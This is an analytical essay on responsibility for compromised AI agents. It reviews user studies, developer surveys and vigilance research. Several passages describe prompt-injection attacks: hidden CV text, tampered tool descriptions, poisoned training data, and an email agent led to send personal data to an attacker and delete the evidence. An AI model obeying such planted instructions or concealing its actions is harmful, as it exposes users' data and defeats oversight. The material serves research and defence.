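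Calling a model reckless helps diagnose a failure, but it does not identify who can fix it. A model's behaviour depends largely on how its maker trained it, so finding that a model was reckless is closer to finding a product defect than a guilty employee. The difference between a reckless model and a bad set-up matters to customers because the vendor is responsible for the model, but the customer may be responsible for the set-up.

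None of the Claude incidents involved an outside attacker. In the running example, the model's fault was a known weakness of LLMs, so blame for it ultimately falls on the vendor that built an agent around the model.

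## Whether people notice that an assistant has been compromised

A vendor may be to blame for building an agent around a weak model. The user may also be at fault, but only if they missed a sign of trouble that they could reasonably have recognised. Several groups of researchers have tampered with an assistant, given people ordinary work to do with it, and checked whether they noticed.

### Nine compromised agents

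Li and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 303 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and about half used LLMs every day. Each participant spent about 40 minutes on three of nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent. The researchers had compromised the agent in every scenario. In trial runs with the model they chose, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time.

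In the hiring scenario, an invisible layer in one CV made the agent exaggerate that candidate's qualifications. In a travel scenario, a tampered tool description made the agent add $10 to one company's fare to make its rival look cheaper. The email agent received a message with instructions to collect personal details from other emails, send them to the attacker, and then delete both the message and its own reply.

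Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Some got a static disclaimer, shown once at the start. Others got a persistent reminder, a small icon and warning beside each of the agent's answers. The rest got an interrupting alert, which stopped them when the agent produced something suspicious and made them acknowledge it before continuing.

The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Participants said they had 8.6% of the time with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Few could explain what was wrong. Participants who saw the disclaimer correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time. The figure for the alert seems to be 17.2%, though the paper labels it inconsistently.

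Participants had expected to do better. Before starting, 75.9% said they often checked what AI systems produced, and 75.3% felt confident of spotting problems. Neither answer predicted whether they would notice an attack. Those who said they often checked noticed 8.26% of the attacks, and the others noticed 8.22%. One student admitted to checking only the first few things the agent did and trusting it after that.

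Li and colleagues also conclude that people recognise risky tasks but fail to act on that knowledge. Participants gave the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, to a medical scenario in which the agent overstated a patient's depression score, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. This conclusion is doubtful because the severity question in the published sample questionnaire comes after a sentence revealing the attack. The ratings probably reflect what people thought once they knew about the attack, and are weak evidence of what they thought while working.

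### Warnings that reassured people

The alert helped most where checking was easy. In the cover letter scenario, participants noticed something 6.3% of the time with the disclaimer and 40% with the alert. In the web search scenario, the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose less in the travel scenario, from 7.9% to 15%, and in the email scenario, from 9.3% to 15%. A person can spot a strange word by rereading a letter but can't tell from a list of fares that one is $10 too high.

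Many participants who missed the attacks trusted AI more afterwards, especially if they had seen a warning, either the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attacks rated the pleasantness of the experience 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed something.

Li and colleagues see these reactions as a sign that well-designed interruptions can earn users' trust. The reactions could also mean that people whom the attacker had just fooled took the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them. If so, a vendor that adds a warning could make some customers less careful and still cite the warning in its defense when something goes wrong.

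The static disclaimer had little effect in either direction, since only 24% of the people meant to see it said they had. It is the cheapest of the three for a vendor to add and the most similar to the warnings in coding-assistant companies' contracts.

### How far to trust these figures

The 8.6% figure almost certainly overstates how often people detected the attacks. Li and colleagues counted anyone who answered "unsure" as having noticed, but people can also be unsure about good work. Researchers would normally correct for this with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that people wrongly find suspicious. Li and colleagues could not measure that rate because every task contained an attack. If people find something questionable in 5% of harmless output, that background suspicion would account for more than half of the 8.6%.

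The missing false-alarm rate may also make the alert look more effective than it would be in practice. Participants saw it only in tasks that contained an attack. A commercial alert would often go off when there was no attack, and users would learn to dismiss it, as browser users did with certificate warnings. Some participants may also have answered that something seemed questionable because they had just seen the alert.

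The group sizes are also unclear. The paper's methods section lists groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results section lists 183, 60 and 60, with no explanation for the change. The gap between the disclaimer and the alert is probably too large for this to matter much. The gap between the reminder and the alert is only five percentage points, so it is weak evidence that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

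The percentages seem to count tasks rather than people. Elsewhere in the paper, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) are counted as having noticed an attack, twice the overall rate of 14.1%. Since each person faced three attacks, the two numbers can both be right if most of those 85 people noticed only one. If so, the same person can notice an attack in one task and miss one in the next, which would make it hard to sort users into careful and careless.

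Participants may also have had an unintended hint. If they filled in the questionnaire after each task, as its wording suggests, they started their second and third tasks knowing that somebody had tampered with the first. That should have made them more suspicious.

Most of these flaws would make people look more observant than they were, so the finding that they usually miss attacks still holds. The main reason to think they might notice more attacks in real life is that they had nothing at stake in the experiment. Someone applying for a job they want would presumably read the cover letter more closely. People also do better when judging is their only task, as it was for the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

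### Insecure code from a tampered assistant

Programmers have an advantage over the user of an email agent because the damage is often in code they can read. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested whether this helps by asking 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. A well-built website stores each password only as a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can easily reverse. Computing the hash should be slow, so that a thief who steals the hashes cannot test billions of guesses.

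In three of the four conditions, developers had an assistant that looked like ChatGPT but recommended MD5, an old and very fast method that experts have long considered unsafe for passwords. The researchers tried reminding developers about security, warning them that the AI's suggestions were insecure, and giving them published guidelines. All three remedies raised awareness, but 32% of the developers warned about insecure suggestions still accepted weak code, wrongly and often confidently believing it was secure.

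Both sides of the argument about blame can use this result. About two-thirds of the warned developers avoided the weak code, and the others could have found out in a minute or two that MD5 is unsuitable. But if a third of paid professionals still use weak code after an explicit warning about a well-known weakness, a vendor or employer cannot rely on warnings to protect the people whose passwords are at risk.

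Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, had found worse results when developers were not warned. They altered a model's training data so that the model suggested insecure code, then gave it to professional developers from three companies. The ten developers whose tool wrote whole blocks of code accepted the planted weakness in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Many skimmed the code and checked only that it worked.

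Ten other developers did the tasks without AI, which shows how much of the harm came from the tool. Only one of the nine who finished the encryption task chose an insecure mode, compared with eight of the ten who used the poisoned tool. But in a database task, nine out of ten developers in each group left the same security hole. An investigator who found that hole in a company's software could not safely conclude that the assistant had caused it, or that a developer working alone would have avoided it.

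Developers do respond when told exactly what to protect. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar password task with assistants that had not been compromised. Telling developers to store the passwords securely significantly improved the results, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect. The paper also describes an experiment from before such assistants were common, in which none of the students who lacked that instruction stored passwords securely.

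An employer can reasonably expect employees to be careful about a danger it has named. A developer can follow the instruction "Store passwords securely", and a colleague can check that they did. Nobody has shown that a general warning such as "Watch out for anything an attacker might have planted" has a similar effect.

### Honest errors that pass the tests

The most detailed evidence about how people check an agent's work comes from an experiment without an attacker. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers oversee a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not reveal. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, and gave them a full list of requirements for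 each task.

One task was to add up the charges on members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but it still passed the tests. A programmer could have exposed the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who miss an error like this feel much the same as people who have caught one, so they have no reason to ask for help.

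Laziness explains only some of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 cases, the check was too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, they examined something that mattered for the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect in the other 30, but failed to fix it in four of those.

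Checking carefully still helped. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to fix an error after finding it. But participants also said they had checked more thoroughly when they succeeded, and comparing each person's two silent-defect tasks gave the same result.

The type of defect mattered at least as much. Nine of 12 participants fixed the missing refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one began as the other ended. A single detection rate for "programmers" is therefore misleading, because the rate depends on what they are asked to find.

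A visible failure may make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came directly after a task that had failed its tests, but in only one of 11 (9.1%) when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure.

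Asking an agent to review its own work is a sensible precaution against unintentional errors. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents can recognise security weaknesses in their own code when asked to review it, but rarely mention them otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in its final message in 11.8% of the cases where its code was vulnerable, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the agent is compromised, even asking may not help, because the attacker's instructions can forbid it to mention the problem, as the hidden text in Pillar Security's rules files did.

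### From honest errors to deliberate ones

These results carry over quite well to one kind of attack, in which the attacker makes an agent write faulty code. The programmer then sees the same code that an honest mistake would have produced. An attacker who planted defects like those in the experiment would have got them past these programmers in 43 of 71 cases. A real attacker might do better by choosing the kind of defect that one person in 12 catches over the kind that nine in 12 catch.

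Participants in the experiment also had more reason to be suspicious than users do at work. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, and participants saw their results halfway through. Their success rate rose from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second. Real compromises are far rarer, and a user may go months without one. If a single correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, almost every attack will reach a user who is not suspicious.

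On the other hand, the tasks did not matter to the participants. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more carefully. Some attacks are also more obvious than a silent defect. A programmer who reads the code is more likely to notice that it sends passwords to an unfamiliar web address than that a refund is missing.

The results provide much less evidence about attacks that leave the requested work untouched. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had a list of requirements to compare with the code, and every defect broke one of them. In the running example, the developer received the bug fix they had asked for. Even a programmer who would have caught all 71 defects could have checked that fix and found it correct, because it would have passed every test and no requirement mentioned the credentials.

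### Whether expertise or suspicion helps

Li and colleagues report that technical experts were worse than other users at noticing attacks, although courts and employers often expect more of professionals. With the disclaimer, experts noticed 6.8% of the attacks and other users 9.6%. The figures were 18.4% and 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% and 26.5% with the alert. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and think that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's output and take for granted how the agent works.

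The evidence for a paradox is weak, and the safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection. The alert group had only 21 experts and 39 other users, the paper reports no statistical test for the comparison, and chance could easily produce gaps of three or four percentage points in groups that small. In the most striking result, no expert noticed when an agent recommended a malicious software package, while 8.1% of other users did. But only some participants did the coding scenarios, which the researchers aimed at people with a technical background, so many of the "other users" may also have been programmers.

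Oh and colleagues also found that none of the eight security specialists who used an AI tool created a secure encryption key, although two of the 12 other developers did. When the researchers asked them afterwards, most of the specialists were familiar with the problems. They said they had been concentrating on getting the program to work in the time available. Eight specialists are too few to show that specialists do worse than other developers, but the study does show that people can know about a danger and still not look for it.

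Experts do better in studies of ordinary coding mistakes. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers from the freelancing site Upwork to build part of a web application, with or without Google's Gemini. The more experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code, while using Gemini made no significant difference to security. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience of using AI agents made no difference.

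Jost and colleagues told participants to pay attention to security, and Dissanayake and colleagues gave theirs a list of requirements to check. Expertise seems to help people find faults when they are looking for them and understand the material. Nobody has shown that it helps them notice when an assistant has begun to work for someone else. An employer could reasonably expect a senior developer to catch more bugs than a junior one, but has little basis for expecting the senior developer to be better at spotting a compromised agent.

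Suspicious people may be better at noticing attacks, though the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that participants who noticed an attack had started out with less trust in AI than those who did not (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). Yet when the researchers divided participants by initial trust, both groups noticed about 8% of the attacks. Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to noticing attacks, with low-trust participants noticing 23.19% and high-trust participants 7.02%. But participants reported that trust in the same questionnaire that asked about the attack, and anyone who had just seen the agent do something strange would naturally say they trusted it less.

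Bad experiences are a more convincing explanation, because they came before the experiment. Participants who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or were unsure whether they had, noticed 9.52% of the attacks, while the others noticed 5.04%. This fits the brief improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure. It also means that if a vendor's agent almost never fails, customers will get little practice at doubting it, and they can hardly be blamed for that.

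### What a careful person could have caught

Li and colleagues describe their attacks in enough detail to estimate what would have exposed each one. These estimates are in the last column of the table, and the experiment did not test them.

| What the agent did | What would have exposed it | Could a careful user have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter | Reading the letter | Yes |
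| Put details of heart surgery into a flight booking | Reading the booking form | Yes, if they saw the form in time |
| Exaggerated a candidate's qualifications | Comparing its claims with the CV | Yes, in a few minutes |
| Overstated a patient's depression score | Adding up the answers on the questionnaire | Yes, in a few minutes |
| Misjudged an applicant's code because of a planted comment | Reading the code and its comments | Yes, if they could program |
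| Invented sources for its answer | Looking up the sources | Yes, with some effort |
| Recommended a malicious package with a plausible name | Finding out the real package's name | Only if they thought to doubt it |
| Added $10 to one company's fare | Asking that company for a quote | Only by redoing the agent's work |
| Emailed personal details to an attacker and deleted the evidence | A record that the agent could not delete | Not by looking at the inbox |

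Careful users had a fair chance of noticing most of these attacks, which supports the view that users are responsible. A doctor who signs a report without adding up nine answers is easy to blame, and so is a manager who rejects a candidate without opening the CV. They owe that care to the patient and the candidate, and would owe it just as much if the agent had simply made a mistake. They need only check the facts their decision depends on, whether or not they suspect an attack.

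Users who could have caught a sign of compromise were not necessarily careless to miss it. With the disclaimer, participants noticed something odd in the cover-letter scenario only 6.3% of the time, though they could have seen the strange spelling by reading the letter. A German word also looks like a harmless glitch, so even someone who saw it might have corrected it and kept using the compromised agent. An employer using a substitution test would find that most colleagues would also have missed a sign that over 90% of people miss.

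The effort of checking also matters. A user who asks every company for its own quote has no use for an agent that compares fares. A reasonable person might do this before an expensive purchase, but not before every taxi ride, and an attacker who adds $10 at a time is relying on that. The malicious package is harder to judge. Looking up its name takes a minute, and a professional about to install unfamiliar software should arguably do it. But the agent was giving the developer the very information they would otherwise have looked up.

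Li and colleagues call people's vulnerability "a structural feature" of how they currently trust agents, and say it does not come from carelessness. Yet they also describe users as the last line of defence and recommend training them with simulated attacks, much as pilots train in flight simulators. Lawyers for a deceived user and for the vendor could therefore both cite the paper.

Their evidence for training is that, among people who saw the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. This is only a stated intention, and people who already described themselves as vigilant did no better in the same experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, because participants understood the results of their checks better in the second half, although they did not check more often. Practice and feedback may therefore help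 with familiar kinds of error, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as easier tasks.

Training cannot help users notice a sign they never see. The approved command in the running example comes close to this, because the prompt hid where the command had come from. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving users the final approval is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible, since they can approve work without understanding it well enough to judge it. The email agent's user was not even asked for approval. The attacker's message and the agent's reply were both gone from the inbox, so the user could have noticed something only if someone had set the agent to ask before sending or had kept a separate record of what it sent.

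## What developers say about trust and what they check

Large industry surveys appear to show many developers accepting output from AI tools they distrust, with use rising while trust falls. These developers seem to be ignoring their own doubts, which would be a reason to blame them. But most of the survey questions about trust concern whether the code works, and only a few smaller studies have looked at how developers protect themselves.

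### Use and trust in the large surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of people every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026. DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese news site, puts the figure at 96% in JetBrains' next report, in November.

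Stack Overflow recruits most of its survey respondents through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so they may not be typical developers. JetBrains recruited mostly through Instagram adverts that did not mention AI, and weighted the answers by region and experience. Both surveys found high AI use with such different methods, so most developers probably do use AI tools.

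The figures on trust are less consistent. Stack Overflow (2025) asked how much developers trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools". Only 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it, whereas 43% had trusted it in the 2024 survey. Then Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of developers had some level of trust, up from 31% the year before. (Its own 2025 results page gives 33%.)

That increase is not real, because Stack Overflow changed the question. It dropped the word "accuracy" and replaced a scale running from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with a list of statements. The 87% combines the first four answers in this table.

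| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusts the output when it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trusts it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Does not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks could easily have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Stack Overflow also asks how favourably people view using AI tools, and those answers barely changed. The favourable share went from 60% to 62% and the unfavourable share from 20% to 22%.

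The earlier fall in trust is also uncertain, because DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found the opposite trend over the same period. TechTarget (2025) reports that the share of DORA's respondents with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while use rose from 76% to 90%. Still, only 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever*. The surveys all show that many developers use tools they do not fully trust, but their results differ on whether trust is falling.

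### Why people use tools they distrust

Part of the distrust in Stack Overflow's 2025 results came from people who avoided AI tools because they distrusted them. About a fifth of respondents did not use AI tools, and the number of answers shows that most of them answered the trust question. If everyone who trusted the tools also used them, about 41% of users trusted them, compared with 33% of everyone who answered the question.

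Using an unreliable tool can also be sensible if its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a function takes a developer 40 minutes to write by hand. Getting a draft from an assistant and checking it takes 12 minutes, and if the draft is wrong, the developer writes the function by hand. If 70% of the drafts are right, the average is 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 24 minutes. If half are right, it is 32 minutes. A developer could lose a lot of trust in the assistant and still save time with it, as long as more than 30% of its drafts were right.

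Many developers seem to use AI more for writing and debugging code than for running live systems, where mistakes are harder to undo. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the main uses are writing code in areas the developer already knows (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

The calculation depends on the check finding the bad drafts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers missed most defects that the tests did not reveal. Trusting output "when I can easily verify it" is a reasonable policy for ordinary bugs but gives little protection against an attacker who leaves the requested work intact.

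Yardim and colleagues note that some developers have little choice about using AI because their employers encourage or require it. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users said lack of trust was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

### Accuracy is not security

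A developer who distrusts an assistant's accuracy expects mistakes, which is different from suspecting that the assistant has started working for an attacker. The developer in the running example could have told Stack Overflow that they "highly distrust" AI output and still approved the setup script, because they were worried about bad code and the script looked like a normal step.

Google Cloud (2025) reports that 30% of DORA's respondents have little or no trust in AI-generated code, which is again mainly about the quality of the work. Stack Overflow did not specify the kind of trust in its 2026 question, but the most popular answer is about verifying the output.

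In 2025 Stack Overflow asked about security separately, and 81% of respondents were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents. Some were probably thinking of what vendors do with their code. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who considers where their code goes and whether a company might train a model on it. A developer can worry about that without considering that a text file could take over the agent.

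In the 2026 survey, 93% of developers also said it was at least somewhat important for AI tools to cite their sources. A reliable record of sources would have helped in the running example, but the surrounding software would have to produce it, since a compromised model can leave a source out or invent one.

An employer therefore can't assume that staff who say they distrust AI are on guard against attacks. If those staff were thinking only of bugs, the employer also can't accuse them of ignoring a risk of attack they had recognised.

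### How developers say they handle permission prompts

Salerno and colleagues addressed security more directly by asking about permission prompts. Of their respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. These shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers, and the same person may read one request closely and skim the next.

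Many respondents look more closely at some requests than at others. When asked what prompts this, 76.6% named requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% named unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant the agent read-only access.

These habits protect against accidents better than against theft. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, but it can read a password and leak it if it has some way to send data out. A developer who followed sensible rules about which prompts deserve attention would probably still have approved the setup script in the running example, because it was a plausible part of the job and did not openly request deletions or higher privileges.

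Most respondents also check the agent's work afterwards. Salerno and colleagues found that 73.9% review its changes by hand, 67.0% look at its logs or written reasoning, and 39.1% use another tool or agent. These checks can catch bad code before anyone relies on it, but they happen too late to stop stolen credentials from leaving the machine. They could still alert the developer in time to cancel the credentials.

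Of the survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only what they could observe, and another had approved an action only for the agent to do something they hadn't expected. The interviewees may have known less than the survey respondents, but it is also harder to overlook gaps in one's understanding in a conversation than when ticking a box.

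The figures are rough. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through industry contacts, Reddit and other social networks, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The permission questions had 107 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points around the 47.7%. Eight people skipped them because they said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and some of those eight may have been clicking through prompts without thinking.

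Vendors' logs do not depend on what people say about themselves, but a high approval rate can also mean that most requests were harmless.

### What developers do when researchers watch

One study suggests that developers who know about security often don't mention it to the assistant. Researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them use AI on coding tasks that raised security issues. Nobody in the coding sessions included security requirements in their first prompt, even those who knew what the requirements should be. Their experience with AI tools did not reliably predict how well they did.

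The engineers still thought about security, but they had moved it from writing the code to reviewing it. This can work if the review is thorough. But Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written without reviewing it more thoroughly overall. They also cite evidence that changes written with AI were merged into projects faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone, though some of the AI-assisted changes may have been simpler. Still, a developer who leaves security for the review may be relying on a check that nobody does properly.

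Yardim and colleagues improved the freelancers' code with a single sentence asking them to make sure the user's password was stored securely. Freelancers told both to use AI and to focus on security scored higher than participants who did not use AI at all. The study also included 21 computer science students, who spent up to seven hours in a laboratory building the registration feature for a university social network.

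Participants in both groups were sceptical of AI tools' security advice. They worried that the advice was outdated or that the code had weaknesses, yet they often copied and pasted the code. Copying despite these doubts is not necessarily careless. In a password experiment from before AI assistants were common, every participant who copied and pasted code handed in a secure solution. Copying is a good decision when the source is good, and developers who explicitly ask for secure code are more likely to get it.

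### An earlier dispute about insecure code

Researchers have also disagreed about whether using an assistant makes code less secure. If it does, a developer might be at fault just for using one. In 2022 Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in three programming languages. According to Yardim and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant produced less secure solutions and were more likely to believe that their solutions were secure. Those who were sceptical and wrote precise prompts did better.

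That same year, Sandoval and colleagues found little difference in security between code written with and without an AI assistant. They asked 58 students to build a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

The studies disagree partly because their tasks differed. Perry and colleagues chose problems such as encryption, where an insecure method runs as well as a secure one, so a developer who accepts the assistant's first suggestion gets no sign that anything is wrong. Students writing C already make many memory errors without an assistant, so there is less room for one to make things worse.

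The two groups also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues judged whether each solution was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line of code. One bad choice in a 200-line program makes the whole solution insecure by the first measure, but counts as only one bug in 200 lines by the second.

Later experiments have not found a consistent effect. Yardim and colleagues mention one in which 25 students using GitHub Copilot seemed to write somewhat more secure code on a complex task, and another in which people fixed vulnerabilities better without an assistant. Jost and colleagues found that neither the free nor the paid version of Gemini made a significant difference. The older results are also a poor guide to current assistants, which have improved greatly since 2022.

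Developers wrote plenty of insecure code before they had assistants. In an experiment that Yardim and colleagues cite, 145 of 307 GitHub users failed to store login details securely. This evidence makes it hard to argue that using an assistant is careless in itself. What the developer asks for and whether they can recognize a secure answer seem to matter more. This doesn't apply to assistants that someone has tampered with, which led many more developers to write insecure code.

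### Carelessness or caution with no outlet

People who blame users can make a good case from the missing security requirements. Asking for secure code takes a few seconds, so a deadline is a poor excuse for not asking. The engineers who knew what to ask for and did not were careless, even if they meant to check the code later.

But everyone in those sessions left out the sentence about security, so an employer using a substitution test would have to look for a cause beyond the individual. One likely cause is that a chat box prompts people to describe what the program should do, and it is easy to forget security while doing that. A team could put the sentence in the project's rules file, which the assistant would receive with every request, or a vendor could include it for all its customers. Either would be more reliable than expecting developers to remember it every time.

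The engineers had also invented informal ways of managing the security risks of AI, none of which their tools or employers supported. This is the best evidence that developers are cautious but have no supported way to act on their caution, since people who didn't care about the risks would be unlikely to invent ways of managing them.

Developers also have little time to review code. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a JetBrains report in which teams said that AI-generated changes were straining reviews. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that developers estimated 42% of their code was generated or assisted by AI, up from 6% in 2023. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if companies worry about AI-generated code. But if a team produces twice as many changes without adding reviewers,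 the reviewers have half as much time for each change, however conscientious they are.

Developers do limit their trust in some ways. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that manual checks still control what reaches live systems. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% of respondents said they would never give an agent full administrator access, and most would also refuse it sensitive data. Software could enforce both limits permanently, but permission prompts require developers to recognise every request that would break them, even when the prompt does not show what the request will do.

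Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach, not only refuse one action at a time. They also warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may be tired of answering.

Giving people more control will not be enough, though. When Yan let participants set rules for an agent in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to answer prompts. People may want to keep control but not know beforehand which actions they will object to, or they may overestimate how carefully they will judge each one later.

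The gap between what developers say and what they do is therefore evidence of carelessness when a developer knows how passwords should be stored but accepts the assistant's code without asking for secure storage or checking the code. It is much weaker evidence against the developer who approved the setup script, because asking for secure code would not have exposed the planted file.

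## How much attention an oversight scheme can count on

A developer who knows about planted instructions and wants to catch them has to get through thousands of harmless prompts first. Psychologists have studied this kind of job since the Second World War, first in radar operators and later in factory inspectors, radiologists and airport baggage screeners. People in these jobs miss rare events even when they try hard, and any scheme that relies on users to approve each action has to allow for that.

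### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He devised a test in which people watched a pointer move in short, equal steps on a blank clock face and had to respond when it occasionally moved twice as far. According to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, the test lasted two hours and people's attention declined after 30 minutes.

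The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they detect, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An employer who responds to an incident by telling staff to read prompts more carefully is relying on the same kind of urging. Researchers have since found similar declines in rats and jumping spiders, so they are hard to blame on a bad attitude.

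The decline has at least two possible causes. People may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a real signal from the background. They may also adopt a stricter criterion, requiring more evidence before they respond, so they report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate find good evidence of a stricter criterion in many experiments. Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity falls, partly because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the two causes are hard to tell apart. Another possibility is that people stop looking for a while.

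One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people start out expecting too many signals and then adjust to how few there are. If that applies to permission prompts, a developer who approves almost everything after a month of harmless requests has correctly learned that harmful ones are rare, and this habit fails only when an attack comes.

The double jump of Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. The vigilance decrement therefore applies best to someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past and is supposed to press "stop" if one looks wrong. Experiments on searching for hidden objects are a closer match for prompts, which require an answer every time.

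### Rare objects in luggage

Baggage screeners also have to give an answer for every bag, and nearly all are harmless. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested people on an artificial version of the job, varying the prevalence, or the share of bags that contained a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed four times as large a share of the targets when the prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

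People who rarely find anything also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Their false-alarm rate falls along with their hit rate, which again suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared target prevalences of 10% and 50% in 60 people and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

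Motivation helps a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward favored one target and prevalence favored another, prevalence had the stronger effect. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven other remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. Disabling an "approve" button for five seconds is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

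Judging a command differs from spotting a knife in an X-ray, so the size of the effect could be quite different for prompts. But if the direction is the same, people at work will miss more harmful actions than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw a harmful action in half of their prompts.

### One malicious prompt in 10,000

The rarity of attacks also affects how likely a refused action is to be bad. Calculating that likelihood requires three rates. The false-alarm rate here is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, the hit rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, and the base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all reviewed actions that are bad.

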